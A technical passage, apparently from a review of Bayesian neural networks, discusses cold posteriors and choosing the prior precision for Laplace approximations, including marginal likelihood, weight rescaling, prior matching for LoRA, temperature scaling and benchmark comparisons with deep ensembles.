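Wenzel and colleagues also objected in principle that a tempered softmax isn't a valid likelihood, because the class probabilities no longer sum to 1. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the missing probability can be assigned to an extra class that never occurs in the data. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that tempered posteriors are ordinary Bayesian posteriors with a different likelihood and prior. It also shows that when the model is wrong, cooling helps only if the posterior at temperature 1 underfits.

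The low confidence can be defended as a consequence of the stated prior. Someone who believed that the logits have a prior standard deviation of 10, and who had seen one label, should have some doubt. On this view, cooling the posterior only avoids admitting that the prior was wrong. This argument is logically sound, but few people choose a prior precision because they believe it. Kapoor and colleagues observe that most practitioners use the same kind of simple Gaussian however noisy the labels are.

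The prior also justifies less of the drop in confidence under linearised Laplace than under exact inference. In the one-weight model with one training point, the prior and the data implied a confidence of 0.92, but linearised Laplace gave 0.74. The prior accounts for at most the drop from 0.966 to 0.92, and the rest comes from the Gaussian approximation.

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) concluded that nobody had fully explained the under-confidence on valid inputs, and the later results suggest it has no single cause.

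### What exact posteriors look like

The one-weight model has a single peak, unlike a real network. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, calculate exact posterior predictions for regression networks with one hidden layer by restricting the hidden-layer weights to a finite number of values and giving the output weights a Gaussian prior. For each setting of the hidden layer, the rest is linear regression, so the exact prediction is a weighted mixture of Gaussians. Each Gaussian's weight in the mixture depends on how well its hidden-layer setting explains the training data.

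With 200,000 hidden layers drawn from a Gaussian, the data reduced the predictive variance below that of the prior, but the predictive distributions often had several separate peaks. Fisher and Marzouk conclude that approximations built around a single peak are over-confident, whereas the approximation in the one-weight model is under-confident. A Gaussian approximation can be too wide around its own peak and still miss the other peaks, so overall it could be either over-confident or under-confident.

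Fisher and Marzouk constructed 1,000 hidden layers that fit the training data equally well but gave different predictions elsewhere. The predictive variance did not shrink as the number of inputs, hidden units and training examples grew in proportion. They interpret this to mean that the prior continues to influence the predictions of overparameterised networks even as the training data grow.

The second result depends heavily on the construction. Every candidate explains the data equally well, so the posterior keeps the prior's proportions. The training data were also synthetic, with random Gaussian inputs. For real images, the best evidence comes from the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study by Izmailov and colleagues, which, according to Kapoor and colleagues, found that standard Gaussian priors gave better results than ordinary training and deep ensembles. Exact inference with an ordinary prior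 therefore needn't be harmful, which makes the approximations more suspect.

### How quickly more data help

In a classical model with a fixed number of well-determined parameters, the variance falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the size of the training set. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested whether neural networks behave similarly. They measured the part of the entropy that comes from disagreement between sampled networks, which usually followed a power law in $N$. The exponents varied unpredictably with the architecture and training method, and with one combination of methods the disagreement increased as $N$ grew. They conclude that even large datasets typically leave some uncertainty that matters.

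The linearised Laplace experiments used the two-moons data, a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, and the full GGN. The training set size $N$ ranged from 5 to 500 and the prior precision from 0.001 to 1. Both the largest and the average eigenvalue of the curvature grew in proportion to $N$, and the uncertainty on test points approached the $1/N$ rate for every prior precision.

Before that, the prior dominates. If $N$ points in one direction each add curvature $c$, and the Jacobian has length 1, the variance is

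$$v = \frac{1}{\alpha + Nc}$$

The variance stays nearly flat until $N$ is around $\alpha/c$. For points with $p = 0.999$, this threshold is about 10 points when $\alpha = 0.01$ and about 1,000 when $\alpha = 1$. The variance starts to fall sooner under the wider prior, but from a value 100 times larger.

The $1/N$ rate also requires $c$ to stay roughly constant, which it won't do if more data make the network more confident. In the one-weight model, the variance fell only from 23.6 to 8.1 as the training set grew from 1 point to 10,000. At the MAP estimate, the gradients from the labels and the prior balance, so $N(1-p) = \alpha w$. The total curvature is therefore about $\alpha w$, and $w$ grows only logarithmically with $N$. The confidence still rose from 0.74 to 0.996 because the logit grew. On clean data that a network can separate perfectly, the variance may fall much more slowly than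 the classical $1/N$ rate.

Measuring uncertainty in the probabilities can hide this. Rosso and colleagues point out that the variance of the probability is roughly $[p(1-p)]^2$ times the variance of the logit, so it can be tiny at confident points even if the logit is uncertain. But this approximation holds only when the logit variance is small. For the lone training point with a logit variance of 90.9, it gives 0.00009, while the true variance of the probability is about 0.15.

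Rosso and colleagues also fine-tuned Phi-2, a language model, on subsets of different sizes and applied a Laplace approximation to the small set of weights they had trained. The uncertainty did not change with the amount of data. They attribute this to the large amount of text the model had already seen in pretraining. Vanishing curvature would produce the same result, because further fine-tuning examples add almost no curvature when the model already predicts them with high confidence. Repeating the experiment with several prior precisions would help separate the two explanations. If the prior still dominates, the logit variance should be proportional to $1/\alpha$.

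## Choosing the strength of the prior

A small prior precision $\alpha$ raises entropy on unfamiliar inputs, but it also lowers confidence on valid ones, because training points that the network predicts confidently constrain the weights only weakly.

Suppose a two-class network has a logit of 3 on every input, which gives a MAP confidence of 0.953, and classifies 92% of valid inputs correctly. The Jacobian always has length 2. On valid inputs it points along a direction with curvature 0.1, so the logit variance is $4/(0.1+\alpha)$. On unfamiliar inputs it points along a direction with zero curvature, so the variance is $4/\alpha$. The last two columns show the validation NLL minus a fraction of the entropy on unfamiliar inputs.

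| $\alpha$ | Confidence, valid | Confidence, unfamiliar | Validation NLL | NLL − 0.25 × entropy | NLL − entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.288 | 0.239 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.283 | 0.228 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.920 | 0.919 | 0.279 | 0.209 | −0.002 |
| 1 | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.290 | 0.192 | −0.103 |
| 0.1 | 0.733 | 0.676 | 0.392 | 0.234 | −0.238 |
| 0.01 | 0.683 | 0.559 | 0.443 | 0.271 | −0.243 |

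At $\alpha = 3$, the network's predictions are calibrated on valid inputs but just as confident on unfamiliar ones. Lowering $\alpha$ to $0.01$ makes the predictions nearly uniform on unfamiliar inputs, but also far too uncertain on valid ones.

### Tuning on held-out data

The simplest method is to try several values and keep the one with the lowest NLL on labelled validation data, which is $\alpha = 3$ here. Kristiadi and colleagues, in their paper on overconfidence in ReLU networks, object that this method uses only points close to the training data. The example supports their objection, since the validation NLL contains no information about the third column.

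Validation NLL also fails when the trained network is already calibrated or under-confident. If the network in the example were right 96% of the time, any added variance would raise the NLL. The search would then push $\alpha$ towards infinity and return the MAP network. This could easily happen with the newer image models that Hekler and colleagues found to be under-confident.

Kristiadi and colleagues therefore add a second set of inputs, drawn from somewhere else, and minimise

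$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\ln p(y_i \mid x_i, \mathcal{D}) + \eta\, H\big[p(y \mid \tilde{x}_i, \mathcal{D})\big]\Big)$$

The $x_i$ are valid inputs with labels $y_i$, the $\tilde{x}_i$ are the outliers, which need no labels, and $\eta$ sets how much the outliers' entropy counts. The data don't determine the right $\eta$. In the example, $\eta = 0.25$ leads to $\alpha = 1$ and a confidence gap of −0.05 on valid inputs. With $\eta = 1$, the best value in the table is $\alpha = 0.01$ and the gap is −0.24.

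Kristiadi and colleagues used $\eta = 0.25$ throughout, with images of uniform noise as the outliers. The resulting under-confidence on test images varied a lot between tasks. The two-class networks described earlier became far too uncertain on ordinary test images. But with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, last-layer Laplace lowered mean confidence on test images only from 97.1% to 92.8%, while confidence on pictures of house numbers fell from 62.5% to 45.9%.

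The choice of outliers matters, as does the choice of context points. A value of $\alpha$ that gives high entropy on noise may raise it only slightly on photographs of unfamiliar objects. If the outliers depend on the same weight directions as the valid inputs, a single $\alpha$ can't make the model uncertain on the outliers and keep it confident on the valid inputs.

### Marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior, requires neither validation data nor outliers. To approximate it, take the product of likelihood and prior at the MAP estimate and multiply by the volume of the Gaussian around it. With $P$ weights, the factors of $2\pi$ cancel and the logarithm is

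$$\ln p(\mathcal{D} \mid \alpha) \approx \ln p(\mathcal{D} \mid w^*) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w^*\rVert^2 + \frac{P}{2}\ln\alpha - \frac{1}{2}\ln\det(G+\alpha I)$$

In terms of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $G$, the last two terms equal $-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln(1+\lambda_i/\alpha)$. They penalise a small $\alpha$, because a wide prior spends most of its probability on weights that fit the data badly. The term with $\lVert w^*\rVert^2$ penalises a large $\alpha$, because a narrow prior makes the trained weights themselves improbable. Setting the derivative to zero gives

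$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\lVert w^*\rVert^2}\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}$$

The sum is the effective number of parameters, which is the number of directions that the data determine. So the best precision is this number divided by the squared length of the weight vector.

For eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0 and a weight vector of squared length 2, the solution is $\alpha = 0.78$. If the squared length were 20, $\alpha$ would be 0.096, and the logit variance for an input with a Jacobian of length 2 along the free direction would rise from about 5 to 42. Anything that makes the weight vector too long can therefore make the network under-confident, and this can happen in at least two ways.

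### Trained weights that are not at an optimum

The formula assumes that $w^*$ minimises the regularised loss for the same $\alpha$. David MacKay's original 1992 procedure alternates between training the network and updating $\alpha$ until both stop changing. Retraining a modern network several times takes too much compute, so people usually update $\alpha$ once without retraining. Ordinary training also stops before reaching a minimum.

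*Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* shows the effect in a toy regression problem, where the error bars were wider than the spread of the targets. The predictions under the usual choice of $\alpha$ moved further from the corrected ones as training went on.

The linearised model has its own loss, which is convex, so gradient descent can find the minimum. The correction fits the linear model's weights to this loss, puts them into the $\lVert w\rVert^2$ term in place of the trained weights, updates $\alpha$ and repeats. The mean prediction is still that of the trained network, and the curvature doesn't need recomputing.

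Normalisation layers cause a more basic problem. They divide activations by their own spread, so multiplying the preceding weights by any positive number $k$ leaves the network's output unchanged. But the weight penalty falls as $k$ shrinks, so the regularised loss has no minimum. The final $k$ depends on incidental training settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

Scaling the weights by $k$ divides their Jacobian entries by $k$ and their curvature by $k^2$. If those weights have a precision of their own, it can scale to $\alpha/k^2$, and the variance in one direction stays the same:

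$$\frac{(J/k)^2}{\lambda/k^2+\alpha/k^2} = \frac{J^2}{\lambda+\alpha}$$

A precision shared by all layers cannot adjust in this way. The paper therefore recommends a separate precision for each normalised group of weights, which usually means one per layer.

The table gives the test NLL with and without the two changes. The mean logits are the same across each row, so only the variance differs. The U-Net reconstructs images, so its NLL can be negative.

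| Network | Usual method | Linear model's weights | Linear model's weights, one precision per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet, MNIST | 0.252 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Transformer, digits as point clouds | 0.310 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| U-Net, image reconstruction | −1.164 | −1.793 | −2.240 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.570 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| ResNet-50 without normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 0.412 | 0.249 | 0.193 |

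Replacing the weights in the formula gave most of the improvement. For the small ResNet, NLLs of 0.252 and 0.017 correspond to geometric-average probabilities of 0.78 and 0.98 for the true digit. Separate precisions made a large difference only for the U-Net and for the ResNet-50 without normalisation, where the theory doesn't require them. Fitting the linear model without its constant term reduced the NLL further on both ResNet-50s, to 0.112 and 0.128 with a single precision.

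### Rescaled weights

The weight vector can also be too long in a network without normalisation layers. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive constant and dividing the weights out of it by the same constant leaves the function unchanged. But it changes $\lVert w^*\rVert^2$ and the determinant in the marginal likelihood, so the best $\alpha$ changes too.

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* measures the effect on a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST. The experiment used 20 copies of the network, with every hidden unit in each copy rescaled by a random factor, typically between about 0.4 and 2.7. All the copies had the same logits to within rounding error, yet the best precision varied by a factor of 4.1, and the final probability for the same class and image differed by as much as 0.26.

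These differences closely follow the length of the weight vector. The rescaled copies had an average squared length of 2,769 and a typical $\alpha$ of 15. Balancing the incoming and outgoing weights of every unit reduced the squared length to 134 and raised $\alpha$ to 198. The ECE fell from an average of 0.068 to 0.043.

Random rescaling is an artificial test. The logarithm of $\alpha$ varied far less when the same network was trained from 20 different starts, with a standard deviation of 0.016 compared with 0.356 for the rescaled copies. A fixed training recipe therefore gives nearly the same $\alpha$ each time, but that value can still be wrong.

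That seems to have happened with an ordinary convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without artificial rescaling. The network had no normalisation layers and very little weight decay, so nothing in training kept its weights well balanced. The table shows results for the Kronecker-factored version over all layers, averaged over three training runs.

| Weights | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap | ECE | NLL |
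|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 0.774 | 0.526 | −0.248 | 0.248 | 0.877 |
| Rescaled to a standard form | 0.773 | 0.643 | −0.130 | 0.130 | 0.734 |

The marginal likelihood also determined the ratio of incoming to outgoing weights in the standard form, and the two were evenly balanced in all three runs.

Rescaling removed about half of the under-confidence. In both rows the ECE equals the size of the gap, so there was hardly any over-confidence in any bin. The remaining gap of −0.130 has several possible causes. The trained weights were still not an optimum for the new $\alpha$, the Kronecker factors only approximate the curvature, and the predictions used the extended probit.

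The method worked much better for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. The MAP network was over-confident, with a mean confidence of 0.90 and an NLL of 0.880. Last-layer Laplace reduced the confidence to 0.81, close to its accuracy of 0.79, and the NLL to 0.759. Randomly rescaling the last layer's input features then lowered the mean confidence to 0.56 and raised the NLL to 1.036, although the MAP predictions did not change.

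Converting the weights to the standard form returned the confidence to 0.81. This was no better than leaving the trained network unchanged, as it was already well balanced. For a network with batch normalisation, the conversion applies only to the last layer, because normalisation breaks the symmetry in the other layers.

The same flaw affects the choice of architecture, another common use of the marginal likelihood. For two networks with 64 and 128 units per layer, trained on CIFAR-10, strongly rescaling the narrower one always reversed their ranking.

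### Setting the prior before fine-tuning

Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, estimate the prior precision before any training takes place. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way to fine-tune a large pretrained model at low cost. It keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$\Delta W = \frac{c}{r}\,UV$$

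Only $U$ and $V$ are trainable. The rank $r$ is their shared inner dimension, and $c$ is a constant. If every entry of $U$ and $V$ has prior precision $\alpha$, each entry of $\Delta W$ has variance

$$\theta = \frac{c^2}{r\alpha^2}$$

The idea is to estimate $\theta$ from the pretrained model's mistakes. In a two-class problem, let $e_n$ be the label of example $n$ minus the pretrained probability, and let $g_n$ be the gradient of that probability with respect to $\Delta W$. A single $e_n$ mostly reflects label noise. But one $\Delta W$ has to explain all the labels, so the errors on two examples that depend on the same weights should be related. To first order, the average of $e_n e_m$ is $\theta\, g_n^\top g_m$, and least squares over all pairs gives

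$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m} e_n e_m\, g_n^\top g_m}{\sum_{n\neq m}(g_n^\top g_m)^2}, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{c}{\sqrt{r\hat\theta}}$$

For instance, if the only pair has errors of 0.3 and 0.2 and $g_n^\top g_m = 60$, then $\hat\theta = 0.001$. With $c = 16$ and $r = 8$, the precision is about 179. If the errors are unrelated, $\hat\theta$ can be negative, and the method then uses the highest precision allowed. Computing the estimate took at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning. Like the marginal likelihood, the method uses the training labels twice, first to set the prior and then to fit the model.

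Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large, a language model, with three datasets of positive and negative reviews and one of news articles on four topics. All methods used the same fine-tuned weights and Kronecker-factored curvature, and differed only in $\alpha$. The unfamiliar inputs were news articles for the review classifiers and film reviews for the news classifier. The AUC is the probability that an unfamiliar text has higher mutual information than a valid one. The figures below are averages over the four datasets.

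| Method | NLL, 1,024 examples | ECE, 1,024 | AUC, 1,024 | NLL, 4,096 examples | ECE, 4,096 | AUC, 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.65 | 0.071 | – | 0.47 | 0.060 | – |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.61 | 0.333 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.116 | 0.82 |
| Prior matching | 0.29 | 0.036 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.027 | 0.82 |
| Validation NLL | 0.23 | 0.027 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.021 | 0.82 |
| MAP with temperature | 0.24 | 0.019 | – | 0.21 | 0.015 | – |
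| Marginal likelihood with temperature | 0.26 | 0.026 | – | 0.20 | 0.019 | – |
| Prior matching with temperature | 0.23 | 0.028 | – | 0.21 | 0.021 | – |

The MAP network was over-confident, and choosing the prior strength by marginal likelihood made it severely under-confident. On the news data with 1,024 examples, this choice gave an ECE of 0.474 at an accuracy of 0.842, so at least 0.316 of the ECE must come from under-confidence. With 64 examples, the variance was so large that accuracy on the four topics fell from 0.855 to 0.398.

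Prior matching had a better NLL than the MAP network in all 46 runs, and about half its ECE. It beat marginal likelihood in every run with up to 1,024 examples. With 4,096 examples, marginal likelihood had the better NLL on two of the review datasets and was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs on the news data, with an AUC of 0.946 against 0.904. But with 64 news examples, marginal likelihood's AUC was 0.36, which is worse than chance.

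When $\Delta W$ is large, the first-order approximation overstates how much the outputs vary, which makes the estimate $\hat\alpha$ too high and the added variance too small. In simulations the method recovered the true prior scale to within 6%, but the classification tasks had 400,000 examples each, and the estimate may be less accurate with fewer.

The estimate also gets worse as the rank grows. It falls as $1/\sqrt{r}$, while the precision with the best validation NLL fell roughly as $1/r$. On the news data with 1,024 examples, the estimate was 1.3 times the best value at rank 4 and 5.3 times at rank 64, and the test NLL rose from 0.367 to 0.486.

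Kuśmierczyk and colleagues attribute this mismatch to linearisation. Before fine-tuning, the prior describes a product of two random matrices, so the variance is proportional to $1/\alpha^2$. After fine-tuning, linearised predictions vary only one factor at a time, with the other fixed at its trained value, so the variance is proportional to $1/\alpha$. A prior that is right before fine-tuning can therefore be too narrow for the predictions afterwards.

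Because the estimate $\hat\alpha$ is available early, it can also serve as the weight penalty during fine-tuning. This greatly improved the calibration of both the MAP network and the Laplace approximation with its prior precision chosen by marginal likelihood, which had been miscalibrated in opposite directions. Maximising the marginal likelihood had given precisions orders of magnitude below $\hat\alpha$, but gave values close to $\hat\alpha$ once the penalty was used. Since the original fine-tuning had no weight penalty, this is strong evidence that the main fault was using weights that were not at an optimum. The penalty reduced accuracy on the smallest training sets, where it kept the model close to its pretrained state.

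### Correcting confidence without changing the prior

Temperature scaling can correct an under-confident posterior. It raises each posterior-averaged probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a $T$ below 1 raises confidence. In the RoBERTa experiments, this reduced the ECE of the marginal-likelihood version from 0.333 to 0.026 with 1,024 examples. The temperature-scaled MAP network did about as well as any of the Bayesian versions on ordinary test data, so the reason to add a posterior would be to handle unfamiliar inputs better.

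Temperature scaling alone does little to reduce confidence on inputs far from the data. In the two-class CIFAR-100 task of Kristiadi and colleagues, it lowered mean confidence on test images from 94.5% to 74.5% but left mean confidence on scaled-up noise at 100%.

A wide prior followed by a low temperature can in principle do better than either alone. In the two-class example at the start of the section, $\alpha = 0.01$ gives confidences of 0.683 on valid inputs and 0.559 on unfamiliar ones. Adding a temperature of 0.31 raises these to 0.92 and 0.68, whereas $\alpha = 3$ without a temperature gives 0.92 on both. This works so well here because every valid input has the same variance. In a real network, valid inputs with above-average variance would stay under-confident while the others became over-confident, and the overall gap would not show either error.

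Fitting the temperature also requires enough validation data. In an experiment with 64 examples in total, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues had only 13 for validation, and fitting a temperature raised the average NLL of prior matching from 0.40 to 0.52.

**Uncertainty units.** Another repair adds variance only where a set of outliers calls for it. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations*, add extra hidden units to a trained network and set their outgoing weights to the original network to zero. The units have no effect on the logits, but those zero weights are uncertain too. The derivative of a logit with respect to such a weight in the last layer is the unit's activation $h(x)$, so in a diagonal approximation each unit adds

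$$\frac{h(x)^2}{\lambda+\alpha}$$

to the logit variance, where $\lambda$ is the curvature for that weight. Training then adjusts the units' incoming weights to give low entropy on valid inputs and high entropy on outliers. For example, take $\alpha = 1$, negligible curvature and a logit of 3. A unit with an activation of 0.1 on valid inputs and 5 on outliers barely changes the confidence on valid inputs, from 0.953 to 0.952, but lowers it to 0.71 on outliers.

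Kristiadi and colleagues trained the units in about 20 seconds, using a reduced-size version of ImageNet as the outliers. They tested last-layer Laplace with and without the units on six sets of unfamiliar images for each dataset. The false-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar images accepted when 95% of valid images are accepted. All values are percentages.

| Data | ECE, without → with | Confidence on unfamiliar images | False-positive rate |
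|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 → 14.8 | 78.7 → 46.0 | 4.9 → 5.8 |
| SVHN | 9.3 → 3.3 | 72.1 → 60.9 | 25.5 → 21.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.9 → 7.5 | 70.7 → 63.8 | 48.5 → 39.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.0 → 5.3 | 53.4 → 41.0 | 78.3 → 71.9 |

Confidence on unfamiliar images fell on every dataset, and detection improved on all but MNIST. Choosing $\alpha$ with the same outliers worked much better than the units on CIFAR-10, where it cut the false-positive rate to 23.7%, but somewhat worse on SVHN (22.0%) and CIFAR-100 (75.4%). Combining the two gave a lower rate than either alone on every dataset (22.9% on CIFAR-10).

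The ECE values are hard to accept. The CIFAR-10 network was right 95% of the time, so over-confidence could account for at most 5 points of its ECE of 10.9, and the rest would have to come from under-confidence. Adding variance should then have made the ECE worse, but the reported ECE improved. The paper may have used a different formula, so these values are weak evidence about calibration on valid inputs.

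**Conformal intervals.** For regression, conformal prediction can guarantee how often an interval contains the true value even if $\alpha$ is badly chosen. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CLAPS*, combine it with last-layer Laplace. Their network predicts a mean $\mu(x)$ and a noise variance $h^2(x)$, and the Laplace variance $v(x)$ of the mean comes on top. For each example in a separate calibration set, they compute the score

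$$A_i = \frac{|y_i-\mu(x_i)|}{\sqrt{h^2(x_i)+v(x_i)}}$$

For 90% coverage with 999 calibration examples, let $q$ be the 900th smallest score. The interval for a new input is $\mu(x) \pm q\sqrt{h^2(x)+v(x)}$. If the calibration examples and the new one come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it exceeds $q$ at most 10% of the time.

This argument holds for any $\alpha$ fixed before calibration. If a poor choice made the total variance four times too large everywhere, all scores and $q$ would halve, and the intervals would stay the same. The prior precision $\alpha$ only affects how the width varies between inputs. A large $\alpha$ removes the Laplace term, leaving only the learned noise. Kim and colleagues choose $\alpha$ by NLL on part of the training data, without using the calibration set.

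On eight regression datasets with a coverage target of 90%, intervals that included the Laplace term covered 89.8% of the test values on average. They were 1.3% narrower than intervals based only on the learned noise, so the Laplace term helped very little. It also made little difference in a synthetic test. In a region with few training points, intervals based on learned noise covered 90.2% of the values, and those with the Laplace term added covered 89.9%. Intervals of constant width covered 84.0%.

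The guarantee from conformal calibration is an average over valid inputs and doesn't extend to unfamiliar ones. Calibration can therefore correct variance that is generally too high on valid data, but the width of the intervals on unfamiliar inputs still depends on $\alpha$.

### A procedure for choosing the precision

1. Measure the MAP network's confidence gap and NLL on labelled validation data. If the network is already under-confident, fit a temperature first, or keep its probabilities and use the Laplace variance only as a separate warning score.
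2. Prepare the weights. In a ReLU network without normalisation layers, balance the incoming and outgoing weights of each unit. In a network with them, use one precision per layer.
3. Maximise the marginal likelihood to get a starting value, with the linear model's fitted weights in the $\lVert w\rVert^2$ term.
4. Multiply the starting precision by factors from about 0.001 to 1,000. At each value, record the gap and NLL on validation data and the mean entropy on a set of outliers.
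5. Decide how much under-confidence is acceptable on valid inputs, for example a gap of −0.02, and take the value with the highest outlier entropy within that limit. This avoids having to pick a weight $\eta$.
6. With at least a few hundred validation examples, try fitting a temperature after the averaging, and check that it doesn't restore high confidence on the outliers.
7. Report the final numbers on fresh valid data and on a different kind of outlier from the one used for tuning.

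## Comparing the result with the MAP network and with ensembles on benchmark data

Even with a well-chosen prior precision, a Laplace approximation should be compared with two simpler options. The MAP network with a fitted temperature takes almost no extra computation. A deep ensemble usually predicts more accurately but requires several training runs.

### A fair test

Methods that add variance to a trained network should all start from the same weights, or a lower NLL may only mean that one training run went better. The comparison should also be repeated over several training runs. In *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, David (2026) trained the same ResNet-18 five times on CIFAR-100 and used predictive entropy to distinguish CIFAR-100 images from images of house numbers. The MAP network's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.021 across the five runs, more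 than the 0.013 by which a deep ensemble beat it.

Every method also needs the same validation data and the same tuning criterion. In the sine-wave regression of Weber and colleagues, a diagonal approximation had a better NLL than the full GGN (0.77 against 0.85) when the prior precision was chosen from a grid by marginal likelihood. When the prior precision and noise level were tuned by gradient descent on NLL, the full GGN was better (0.51 against 2.58). Because the ranking depended on the tuning procedure, a comparison that tuned the two methods differently could reflect the tuning rather than the methods.

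The comparison should apply temperature scaling to both the MAP network and the averaged probabilities of every other method. If the MAP network isn't scaled, a Laplace approximation can score better simply by lowering confidence everywhere, which a single temperature parameter could also do. Scaling only the MAP network would give it a correction that the other methods don't get.

Comparisons with ensembles should also match the amount of computation. In David's logs, training one network took 505 seconds, fitting and testing last-layer Laplace added 94, and an ensemble of five took 2,444. A fair comparison for that ensemble is a larger network trained for about as long, with the Laplace approximation then applied to it. At test time, the ensemble can need less computation, since it takes five forward passes while a method that averages 25 sampled networks takes 25.

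The measures to report depend on whether the inputs have correct labels:

| Inputs | Measures |
|---|---|
| Valid test inputs | Accuracy, mean confidence, confidence gap, NLL, ECE |
| Corrupted test inputs, for each severity | The same, with all settings fixed on clean data |
| Inputs from none of the classes | Mean confidence, mean entropy, AUROC |

A comparison should report results for each corruption severity separately, because an under-confident model can look calibrated on corrupted images once its accuracy has fallen to the level of its confidence.

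### Why an under-confident model can rank inputs well

AUROC depends only on how often unfamiliar inputs get higher uncertainty scores than valid ones, so applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves it unchanged. For example, a model with a confidence of 0.52 on every valid input and 0.51 on every unfamiliar one has a perfect AUROC of 1.

Suppose a calibrated two-class MAP network has a confidence of 0.99 on half the valid inputs, 0.80 on the other half and 0.90 on every unfamiliar input. Suppose also that a Laplace approximation adds a logit variance of 4 on valid inputs and 100 on unfamiliar ones.

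| Method | Confidence, valid | Confidence, unfamiliar | AUROC | Gap, valid | NLL, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.99 and 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.278 |
| Laplace | 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.59 | 1 | −0.07 | 0.304 |
| Laplace with temperature 0.62 | 0.99 and 0.80 | 0.64 | 1 | 0 | 0.278 |

Laplace has a better AUROC but a worse NLL. Fitting a temperature after the averaging corrects the NLL without affecting the AUROC, because with two classes it never changes how inputs rank by confidence. The correction is complete here only because all valid inputs have the same variance. If the unfamiliar inputs had also received a variance of 4, every confidence would have fallen and the AUROC would have stayed at 0.5.

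With more than two classes, dividing the logits by a temperature can change how inputs rank by entropy, because entropy depends on all the logits and the same division can affect two inputs differently. In David's experiment, temperature scaling raised the MAP network's AUROC from 0.849 to 0.870. An AUROC gain over an unscaled MAP network may therefore come partly from rescaling the logits.

### The case for Laplace in 2021

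David MacKay applied the Laplace approximation to neural networks in 1992, but it was still much less popular than ensembles when Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues set out to revive it in *Laplace Redux* (2021). They attributed its limited use to its reputation for being slow, hard to implement and less accurate than its rivals. Their PyTorch library, laplace, adds the approximation to an existing network in a few lines of code. They concluded from their experiments that the approximation was competitive with the more popular methods and needed much less computation.

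By default, the library treats only the last layer as uncertain. It can choose the prior precision using either marginal likelihood, which Daxberger and colleagues call the more principled option, or validation data. Two later benchmarks used last-layer Laplace with Kronecker-factored curvature. David chose the prior by marginal likelihood and got very poor calibration, while a large ImageNet benchmark used cross-validation and got good calibration.

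### Last-layer Laplace on CIFAR-100

David held out 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images for validation and averaged results over the five networks. The AUROC again measures how well entropy separates the test images from images of house numbers.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.743 | 1.040 | 0.096 | 0.849 |
| MAP with temperature | 0.743 | 0.960 | 0.028 | 0.870 |
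| Last-layer Laplace, extended probit | 0.739 | 1.492 | 0.368 | 0.903 |
| Last-layer Laplace, sampled | 0.724 | 1.356 | 0.262 | 0.874 |
| All-layer linearised Laplace, 30 directions, rescaled | 0.743 | 0.985 | 0.041 | 0.843 |
| Tubular low-rank Laplace | 0.744 | 0.951 | 0.013 | 0.867 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.779 | 0.805 | 0.017 | 0.862 |

The ECE does not show whether a model is over-confident or under-confident. The MAP network was over-confident, since a temperature of 1.38 corrected most of its calibration error. Last-layer Laplace with the extended probit was wrong on 26.1% of the images, so at least 0.107 of its ECE must come from under-confidence. Probably nearly all of it does, because David describes the approximation as strongly over-dispersed. Its mean confidence would then be about 37%, although it was right on 74% of the images. It still had the best AUROC in the table, so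 the pattern in the two-class example also occurs in practice.

The two last-layer rows use the same Gaussian over the weights, and linearisation changes nothing in the last layer. They differ in the final step, where one averages the softmax over samples and the other uses the extended probit. The extended probit mishandles errors shared by all the logits, which may account for much of the extra 0.106 in ECE.

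The setup also inflated the variance. David computed the curvature from 5,000 of the 45,000 training images without scaling it up, and selecting the prior precision by marginal likelihood gave a value of about 4.9. At that precision, a direction with a curvature of 90 on the full training set would have a variance of 0.011. With one ninth of that curvature, the variance is 0.067. The comparison is therefore a harsh test of last-layer Laplace.

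David also tried choosing the precision by validation NLL on three of the networks. The selected value was always the top of the search range, 10,000. At that precision the variance almost disappears, and the NLL was 1.042, almost the same as the MAP network's. David concludes that last-layer Laplace doesn't usefully improve calibration here unless it collapses to the MAP network.

This result is surprising. If all the logits at an input have the same variance $v$, the extended probit divides them all by the same number, which amounts to temperature scaling with

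$$T = \sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$$

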